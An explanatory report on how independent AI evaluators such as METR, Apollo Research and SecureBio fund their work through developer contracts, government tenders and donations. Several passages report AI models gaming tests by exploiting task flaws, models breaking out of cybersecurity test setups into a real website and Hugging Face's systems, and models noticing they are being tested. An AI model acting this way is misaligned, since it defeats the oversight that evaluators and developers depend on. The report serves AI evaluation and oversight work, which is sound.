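# Paid pre-deployment assessments as a funding base for independent AI evaluation organizations

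## What pre-deployment assessments are and who pays for them

A pre-deployment assessment is a test or review of an AI model by an outside organization before the model's public release. Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run most safety tests themselves and bring in outsiders for some of the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used outside evaluators, which may be nonprofits, companies or government bodies. Evaluators look for abilities and habits that could make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a tendency to deceive the people supervising it.

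The evaluator usually runs its own tests on an unreleased version of the model through an API, the same kind of software connection that paying customers use. Some assessments involve no new testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, which OpenAI had retrained to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the large developers could have repeated that experiment, so the evaluators spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI also asks individual specialists to try tasks from their own field on a model and record their judgments in a survey.

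The public mostly learns about this work from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports pre-deployment evaluations. The developer writes the card and so decides how much of an evaluator's work to include.

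An audit is narrower and more demanding. It checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard or law. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that an auditor of frontier AI needs deep access to information the company keeps private. No auditing yet met their full definition. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, they counted among the first examples a review by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

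Since March 2026, evaluators have also worked inside developers' offices, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such visit, in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. These visits need not precede a release, so they aren't strictly pre-deployment assessments, but they draw on the same small pool of people.

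In open research, the evaluator chooses the questions and publishes its methods and results. Open research and assessment can be hard to tell apart. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement, and METR could choose their subjects without anyone's permission.

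### One assessment from start to finish

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and then published a dated log. METR took no payment, but a paid evaluator would presumably follow much the same steps.

Before testing starts, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI offers compensation, which some evaluators decline. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

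According to its log, METR got access to an early version of the model on November 4. The next day it could see the model's written reasoning, and it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained and used the model. METR received a second version on November 7 and answers to its most critical questions on November 10. On November 11 it learned that the second version was the final one. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally run its tests again. METR produced its final results after that notice and sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

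The main test used a method that METR had developed in its own research. AI agents attempt 170 software tasks, and METR knows roughly how long each takes a person, mostly from timing contractors. It fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time a person needs, then finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For this model, that length was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

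Much of this runs automatically, but some of it requires skilled staff. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR's staff reviewed the 27 by hand and judged 14 of them to be real cases. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the central estimate by about an hour. On a ten-day timetable, staff can't postpone this review until they finish a research project.

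OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, which METR published on November 19. System cards usually give readers much less information than a report like this. One chapter of the GPT-5.6 card covers three outside evaluations in about a page each. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI included a sentence saying that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, assessed two pre-release versions from April 2 to 9, 2026.

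That sentence comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of access times by miclchen. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also covers only models for which someone disclosed a duration. The periods are short. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5. The UK government's institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Demand for evaluators' work therefore probably comes in bursts, on dates the client sets.

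### The main evaluators

METR measures how much AI agents can do without human help and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research, based in London, specializes in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* cites Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tests of the model o1. SecureBio tests whether models give dangerous help in biology, partly with its Virology Capabilities Test. FAR.AI is a nonprofit research group that also tests models and their safeguards.

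Two of the best-known evaluators are companies. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded in every simulated network attack but passed only 52% of the tests of evading detection. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to break models' safeguards, in part through public contests with cash prizes.

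The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. The UK institute also helps shape third-party evaluation. UK AISI (2026) describes a first guidance document from an international network of such institutes, meant to support third-party evaluators.

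The same organizations repeatedly appear as pre-deployment testers. For example, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its model o3 before release, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes.

### Four sources of money

Donations fund much of the nonprofit work. METR relies mainly on gifts from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments for 2025, and its main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

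Developers also pay for assessments. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, a developer may need a test designed for a specialized field or extra help during intensive testing, among other reasons for hiring an evaluator. The evaluator's staff may learn something they can publish from designing a new test, but when hired as extra help they mostly run existing tests.

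Government contracts are another source of funding. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Governments also give grants, and the UK institute, itself an evaluator, appears on METR's list of supporters.

The last source is in-kind support, meaning free model access or computing credits in place of money. Organizations differ on whether it counts as compensation. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments and no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls significant free tokens (the units of text by which developers meter and bill model use). OpenAI lists API credits among its forms of compensation, so METR's free tokens would count as compensation under OpenAI's definition. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has acknowledged the free access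 as one of several conflicting incentives.

The four sources also overlap. FAR.AI is developing tests of manipulation by AI for a consortium of the European AI Office, a public client, but at least part of the money is private. It comes from a grant by Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving.

### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, lists the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to the organization that ran it and that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. The other 166 or so, a little over two per card, came from a small group of outside evaluators that appear repeatedly in different developers' cards.

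The study found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported those evaluators, and that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The comparison with chance matters because in a small network, a few funders would support several evaluators even if funding were allocated at random. Some developers funded the evaluators that helped to evaluate them.

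How often that happens is much less certain, because the researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Foundations often announce their grants, but the contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to say what OpenAI paid it. The map therefore probably understates developers' money relative to donors', though nobody outside can say by how much. System cards also sometimes leave evaluators unnamed, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and an unnamed evaluator can't be matched to a funder. Even a complete map of funders wouldn't show what each payment bought. A general grant to a nonprofit supports both its assessments and its open research, and only the nonprofit's own accounts show the split.

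The 68% covers only what developers cite in their system cards, and much outside work never appears there. Outside evaluations are scarce in the cards but may be a good deal more common elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a related study of tests for problems such as bias and environmental impact, drew on 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources.

### From informal pilots to a paid service

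These assessments did not begin as a business. The earliest entry on METR's list is its work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when its team was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR explained that this work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits as some readers had thought. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version. METR still includes similar cautions in its reports. For example, METR (2026) told readers not to treat its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust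 formal oversight.

The 2024 note also set out what METR would weigh before taking on more assessments, including whether it could hire enough people for the extra work without detracting from its top priority, the science of evaluation. Charnock and colleagues likewise warn that embedded assessments may slow or displace an evaluator's other work.

Epoch AI, a research group that takes paid commissions alongside its public work, says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and uses the profits mainly to subsidize its public research. Other evaluators might want such income to help them hire. Barnes says that hiring is the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising constrains hiring because AI companies compete for the same people at very high salaries. Contract income could pay those salaries, but some of the people it pays for would have to run the client's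 tests on the client's schedule, so paid testing could displace open research as well as fund it.

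## Developer contracts: payment, access and the right to publish

Whether paid testing helps or hurts an evaluator's open research depends a good deal on its contract with the developer. The contract covers what the evaluator will test, what it gets in return, which versions of the model it can use and for how long, what it must keep secret, and who approves its report. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts but calls them illustrative, so individual evaluators may have negotiated different terms. Much of what outsiders know about other developers' terms comes from those developers' answers to a survey.

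### Fees and computing credits

OpenAI offers every assessor direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both, regardless of the results. In July 2025, four months before it published these terms, the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants "in some instances", also regardless of their findings. Offering this to every assessor may be a new policy or a fuller description of an old one. The institute had asked about testers with no financial ties to the company, a condition that, read strictly, would exclude any evaluator that takes a fee.

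OpenAI's promise covers only the fee for one assessment, so the prospect of being hired again could still put pressure on the evaluator's judgement.

Google DeepMind compensates its outside evaluators for their time, according to the next edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published later in 2025. Such payment covers the hours that staff spend testing the model, but unless the rate includes a margin, the evaluator has to fund the earlier work of developing the test some other way. Neither company's statement includes a price.

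Free credits can be worth a lot because testing uses more and more computing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI's simulated network attacks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that test didn't reach the limit of what the models could do. An evaluator without free credits might have to stop much earlier.

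Credits can't be used to pay salaries, so an evaluator that accepts only credits from a developer must pay its staff with other money. Its donors then in effect pay for part of the developer's testing. They may be happy to do so, since they get an assessment done without the developer's money, but their money could have gone to open research instead.

### Who chooses the method

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by their function for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation. The function matters for research because it largely determines whose ideas the evaluator's staff work on.

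In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. It may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, review whether those tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, or check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. Evaluators mostly rerun tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments was an example of confirmation. The reviewers' recommendations changed the final experiments, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The public could therefore see some of what the reviewers contributed, but through OpenAI's documents.

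An evaluator can still learn from confirming earlier results. The Forum notes that reruns often uncover mistakes in the original testing, or show that a model's score changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. Other evaluators would want to know about these problems, but the contract may not allow anyone to disclose them.

Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, which the evaluator develops and selects. The Forum's examples are METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming. Robustness also includes attempts to break a model's safeguards. Paid work comes closest to open research here, because the developer is paying for the use of methods that the evaluator may well have developed anyway.

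Supplementation covers the specialized tests and extra help that developers buy for their own internal use. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. A biosecurity group might build an excellent test under such a contract and never get to publish it.

These functions can overlap in one contract. Google DeepMind's evaluators choose their own methods, which suggests robustness, but they hand over their analyses, raw data and test materials to the company. Its own experts then rate how severe the problems are and write the reports, so the evaluators don't decide what readers learn about the tests.

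Developers also specify parts of the method in open-ended work. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its software for coding agents, and gives them guidance on how to get the strongest performance from a model. The software around a model controls its tools and what it remembers, so a test with poor software could make a dangerous model look safe. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when that software condensed earlier steps instead of losing them. However, an evaluator that already has its own setup has to run a second one to meet OpenAI's request.

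The developer can also influence the choice of subject. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has named four areas it wants outside assessors to work on. An evaluator can probably get OpenAI to support some of its research in those areas, but would probably need other funding for research outside them.

### How long evaluators get, and with what

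The Future of Life Institute asked developers to report the longest continuous access and the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator before release. A "helpful-only" model is one the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure its knowledge and not just its refusals.

The table combines the developers' answers from both 2025 editions. Its last two rows come from agreements OpenAI made in November 2026 for longer visits to its offices rather than ordinary pre-deployment assessments. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its visit in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research describes the other visit in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

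| Developer and model or agreement | Longest access | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 and GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks for each | Helpful-only model | OpenAI must approve reports on pre-release testing; independent tests of the released model need no approval |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | API with safety filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | API access to early versions | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
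| xAI: Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only model | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI): GLM-4.6 | Not given; 3–5 weeks for an earlier model | Helpful-only model | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |
| OpenAI with Transluce, 2026 | 6 weeks | Several models, at least one of them internal-only, with their written reasoning | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
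| OpenAI with Apollo Research, 2026 | 4 months | Selected public and unreleased models and versions saved during training | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

The institute found nothing from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud about outside evaluations. But developers can change their practices quickly. In July 2025 xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, but a few months later it reported the longest period of access of any developer in the survey.

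These are the longest periods, so many evaluators will have had less time. Even so, OpenAI's two to three weeks are shorter than the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU's Code of Practice. Short periods limit research because an evaluator with a week can do little except run its existing tests. New methods take much longer, and the Forum itself warns that developing them requires substantial time and resources.

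No respondent to the institute's 2025 survey reported access beyond a helpful-only model. The questionnaire listed two deeper levels, one that lets evaluators train the model further and another that lets them read and change its internal workings. Some research on hidden aims needs that kind of access, and evaluators could do it only on models with public weights.

Some developers also limit how much evaluators can use a model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers get, while Z.ai set no limit. A limit can prevent an evaluator from repeating a test often enough to get a precise result.

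The developer's retention of test questions is a less obvious issue, but it may matter more to the evaluator's finances. A test loses its value if its tasks or answers end up in a model's training data, because the model can then do well from memory. Evaluators spend years building private sets of tasks, and a developer that logged those tasks could accidentally train on them. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they don't retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers the same on request, but warned that it isn't always technically possible with new models before release. An evaluator that can't get this protection might hold back its best tasks.

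### What stays secret

OpenAI's contract excerpts make nearly everything confidential by default, including what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the work the evaluator produces, and the contract itself. The evaluator may use its work for noncommercial research and publication if it discloses nothing confidential without written permission and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand.

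The clause on unreleased models covers every version that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, along with that version's outputs and any work the evaluator did with it. Once OpenAI releases the final version, results from that version fall outside the clause, though the evaluator still needs approval to publish. But evaluators often start on an early version, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Early versions and helpful-only models may never be released, so some of the most informative results from an assessment could stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agrees to disclose them.

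Another excerpt, apparently from an agreement with researchers instead of suppliers, is more generous. Most confidentiality obligations end two years after OpenAI discloses the information, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is still a long time in this field, and a result may be of only historical interest once nobody uses the model.

Evaluators can avoid some of these restrictions by running their tests again after the model is released and publishing whatever they find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on a released model. But they have to pay for the testing twice, and their results arrive after the decision to release the model. The results also leave out any findings that require access to a helpful-only version.

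OpenAI does approve reports, and it lists METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after its review. The list doesn't show how often OpenAI has refused or cut a report, because the evaluator would probably have to keep that confidential too. Before publishing a system card, OpenAI shows evaluators its summaries of their findings.

Developers may want a delay as well as a review. OpenAI's principles of September 2026 include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin. A delay is sensible when an evaluator has found a way to break a safeguard, since an early report would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues mention a harsher term, an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. They offer it as a way to make developers less nervous about taking part, and don't report that anyone has used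 it. An evaluator that accepted such a clause could use weeks of staff time and have nothing to publish.

### What the evaluator can use again

An evaluator can earn a surplus if it builds a test once and uses it for several clients. The terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts may make that difficult. They let the evaluator use its work for noncommercial research, but a paid assessment for another developer is presumably commercial. The wording would also allow OpenAI to own the work and license it back to the evaluator.

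An evaluator can probably keep using a test that it developed before the contract, for example with a grant, because the confidentiality clause exempts information it already had. The excerpts don't define the evaluator's "work product", and a lawyer might read them differently. If this reading is right, an evaluator does better to develop its methods in open research before applying them under contract, because a test developed for one client under these terms could be hard to sell to the next.

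METR repeatedly measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. OpenAI's playbook cites these measurements as a good example of a fixed setup, in which every model gets the same tasks and scoring, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. Even a routine assessment then contributes to open research by adding a point to a series that anyone can use.

Even a fixed test setup needs ongoing work, however. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it had to evaluate models again to keep the results comparable. Staff also have to check each new model for cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's task length at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for such problems in every assessment. A fixed setup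 may also understate what a model can do with software that suits it better, so a client that wants both a comparison with older models and an estimate of the model's full ability is asking for two tests.

### Safer testing of more capable models

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of two outside cybersecurity evaluations in July. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access to make its test more realistic, but had not clearly told the models how they could use it. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline but misconfigured it, and a model broke into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The evaluators were using configurations with reduced safeguards to measure the models' underlying ability.

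Both evaluators then had a lot of unplanned work. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, stopped the related evaluations and investigated. Irregular paused its evaluations, started an audit and added safeguards. It also found related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. Sharing one environment among several clients saves money, but a single mistake can affect all of them.

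OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it handles outside testing, but did not set out finished rules. The review covers how to identify risky evaluations, when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to isolate and monitor the models, when to stop a test, and how quickly evaluators must report an incident. Stricter requirements on these points would probably make assessments more expensive, because an evaluator would need security engineers and people to watch the tests as they run, however few assessments it sold. A large evaluator could afford this more easily than a small one. If the contract pays only for hours of testing, the evaluator would have to cover the extra cost from its other income.

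A contract that went wrong may lead to useful public research. Irregular is writing a white paper on how to contain models safely during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI plans to help share the findings with other evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the nearly finished model comes too late. Some of the most serious risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with API access can't see. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may not show how they would behave otherwise. Apollo's main example is an incident that no test of a final version could have caught. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped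 a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Apollo does embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this argument. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, reach a similar conclusion and supply some evidence for it. They cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's mentions that it might be in a test rose from 2% of cases to over 20% during one phase of training. An evaluator who saw only the final version could not have traced that rise or looked for its cause. Charnock and colleagues don't think embedded work replaces testing before release, which remains important and usually needs only API access.

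Apollo Research also makes an economic case for outside assessments. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can learn. But it argues that detecting scheming is a specialized skill and not central to making a product, so one outside group could develop the expertise and spread its research costs across several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal practice. An evaluator with only one cooperative client would have to recover the whole cost from that client or from donors.

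On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first agreements of this kind, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If all six work full-time, that is two years of staff time on one client, compared with three weeks for the single METR employee who made the first embedded visit to Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They expect this to burden evaluators more than developers, because so few organizations can do the work, but they think demand may eventually help evaluators grow.

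Transluce is taking no payment for its visit. OpenAI covers computing and provides the equipment and workspace, but Transluce has to fund its staff's salaries. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, which could make it hard to replace someone who is needed on another project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. Charnock and colleagues discuss such periods, in which an evaluator must wait before joining one of the developer's competitors. A rule like that might deter applicants whom evaluation organizations already struggle to hire.

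The publication terms are in some ways better than those in OpenAI's earlier excerpts. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings, including anything it has to leave out of the public version, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But although talking to employees is one of the main reasons to work inside a company, Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

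Critics also doubt that OpenAI is providing the access it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the program, partly because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let evaluators in.

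Embedded work may not take staff away from research. Apollo will continue research it has already done with OpenAI, examining whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. It can study training records that no grant could buy, and it will publish two reports. METR, too, would set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen. Goodfire, by contrast, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. It will publish some results, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

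Regular assessments could also make staff time easier to plan, because evaluators who know months ahead when an assessment will start can arrange their research around it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers at once, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

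Embedded work may conflict with income from ordinary testing, however. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer and to have funding that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. The letter doesn't define "significant". If paid pre-deployment assessments count as significant business, an evaluator that earns much of its income from testing a company's models would have to give up that income before it could embed staff there.

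## Government contracts and grants

Evaluators that want to rely less on developers can seek government contracts or grants. Under a contract, the government specifies the deliverables and pays the evaluator to produce them. Under a grant, it funds research that the evaluator has proposed, usually within a broad theme.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), awards both contracts and grants. It hired the consultancy Deloitte for chemistry tests and promised "detailed guidance" for each deliverable, according to the DSIT notice *AISI ChemBio* (2025). The institute's Challenge Fund offers research grants of £50,000 to £200,000 (DSIT, 2025). The fund has priority research areas, but DSIT's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* also invites proposals on other topics, so an evaluator could ask for money to develop a method it already had in mind.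 Even the largest grant would probably pay for only one or two researchers for a year.

### Ownership and publication

A government that buys a test may want to keep it secret. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a procurement notice that shares its name with the law, the European Commission asks contractors to build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the questions out of developers' training data, but other researchers can't use or check the tools, and the evaluator probably can't sell them to anyone else. The Commission also asks contractors to adapt existing public evaluations, which presumably stay public.

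UK contracts may also leave the evaluator little control. In December 2025, DSIT commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to study AI in critical infrastructure. DSIT's order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), excludes the supplier's own terms and lists no special terms. DSIT bought some of its model evaluations through the same purchasing system, so an evaluator that wants particular publication rights would presumably have to negotiate them as special terms.

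The form also treats the supplier's technical bid and cost breakdown as confidential for the length of the contract. Outsiders can therefore see what the government paid, but not how many days of work it bought or whether the supplier had a surplus to spend on open research.

Research grants usually leave the recipient freer to publish than contracts do, since the funder is paying for knowledge rather than a product. A funder might still ask a grantee to withhold test questions, or details that would help someone build a weapon.

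### The EU tender

Under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate models itself and ask developers to reduce the risks it finds. In 2025 it invited bids for outside help with this work in a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the tender's value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending program, so developers don't pay for the work directly.

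*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the budget of each lot, and these add up to the same total. The European Commission's July listing of the call, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives a slightly higher estimated value of €9.33 million. The table uses the lower figures, which are budgets, not the prices in the signed contracts.

| Lot | Budget | Announced participants |
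|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2. Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not identified |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, with academics from Leiden and Oxford |
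| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not identified |

METR's paid advice to the AI Office concerns the same risk as Lot 3.

The first five lots cover much the same services, in amounts that vary by lot. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They then build new tests, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing a model's risk. They brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods. The office can also request complex evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

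Some of this work is close to open research, such as working out how a model could help someone make a weapon and deciding which test results should cause alarm. The briefings are more routine. On-demand evaluations are the hardest to plan for, because the AI Office decides when it needs them and the contractor must then find people to do them.

The contracts are long for this field. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists Lot 5 as running from January 2026 to late 2028. FAR.AI's contract for Lot 1 also runs for three years, which is long enough for an evaluator to hire someone instead of reassigning a researcher from another project.

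### What one partner might earn

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the six organizations in Lot 1 divide the work. FAR.AI leads and contributes experience in attacking models' safeguards, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on governance and risk modeling. Among the subcontractors, GovAI helps with threat models, Nemesys Insights provides expertise in CBRN threats, and Equistamp builds the evaluations.

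The partners haven't announced how they divide the money. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million and the AI Office pays it evenly over three years, the group receives €600,000 a year. The table shows three possible ways to split that sum.

| Assumed split | FAR.AI | SecureBio and SaferAI, each | Subcontractors, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all six | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
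| 20% to the subcontractors, the rest shared equally by the partners | €160,000 | €160,000 | €40,000 |
| 50% to FAR.AI, 30% to the other partners, 20% to the subcontractors | €300,000 | €90,000 | €40,000 |

SecureBio would get between €90,000 and €160,000 a year. If a staff-year costs €200,000 including salary, computing, security and overhead (an illustrative figure), this would pay for roughly half to four-fifths of one person. It would pay for less if the winning bid were below the published budget.

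The funding is small for the work SecureBio (2026) describes. SecureBio will fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats they miss. It will also check the quality of the tests, compare models' scores with those of human experts, and build software to make biological evaluations easier to run. Recruiting enough experts for a good comparison could use up a large part of a year's funding.

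SecureBio may have a larger share or lower costs than the estimate assumes. It also begins with tests it has already built, so the Commission benefits from earlier research without paying for all of it. But if the estimate is about right, the contract will probably leave little surplus for open research, and donors may have to cover part of the cost. Donors already support FAR.AI's related work on manipulation through the Founders Pledge grant. That grant might fund research beyond the contract, so it doesn't prove that the EU pays too little.

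Even if FAR.AI received the whole €600,000 a year, the money would add little to the more than $30 million in commitments it secured for 2025. The contract may be more valuable to FAR.AI for the influence it gives over how a regulator measures risk.

SecureBio calls the EU award its second major government contract for biological evaluations. The first came from CAISI, the US government's testing center, but SecureBio's announcement doesn't give the value or date of that contract. Two public clients with similar needs could be worth more to an evaluator than the two contracts considered separately, because SecureBio can probably use the same software and network of virologists for both, even if each client insists on its own private questions.

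### What the UK institute buys

UK procurement notices give contract values, which developers don't publish for their assessments. The UK institute was buying tests by early 2024, when it hired Irregular for cyber evaluations and advice. The contract began at £195,434, and DSIT later raised it to £293,151 and extended it to late April (DSIT, 2024). The research nonprofit FutureHouse received £235,084 for biology tests over about the same period (DSIT, 2024).

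Irregular won a second contract that September, worth £459,000 over nine months. Under the notice from DSIT (2024), the company was to plan and design a full set of tests for dangerous abilities and advise the institute on how to use them. PublicTechnology reported that, after a first month spent agreeing on the details, the company had to meet one of the institute's researchers every week. The institute was buying a close collaboration with its own researchers, from which both sides could learn, although it still set the subject.

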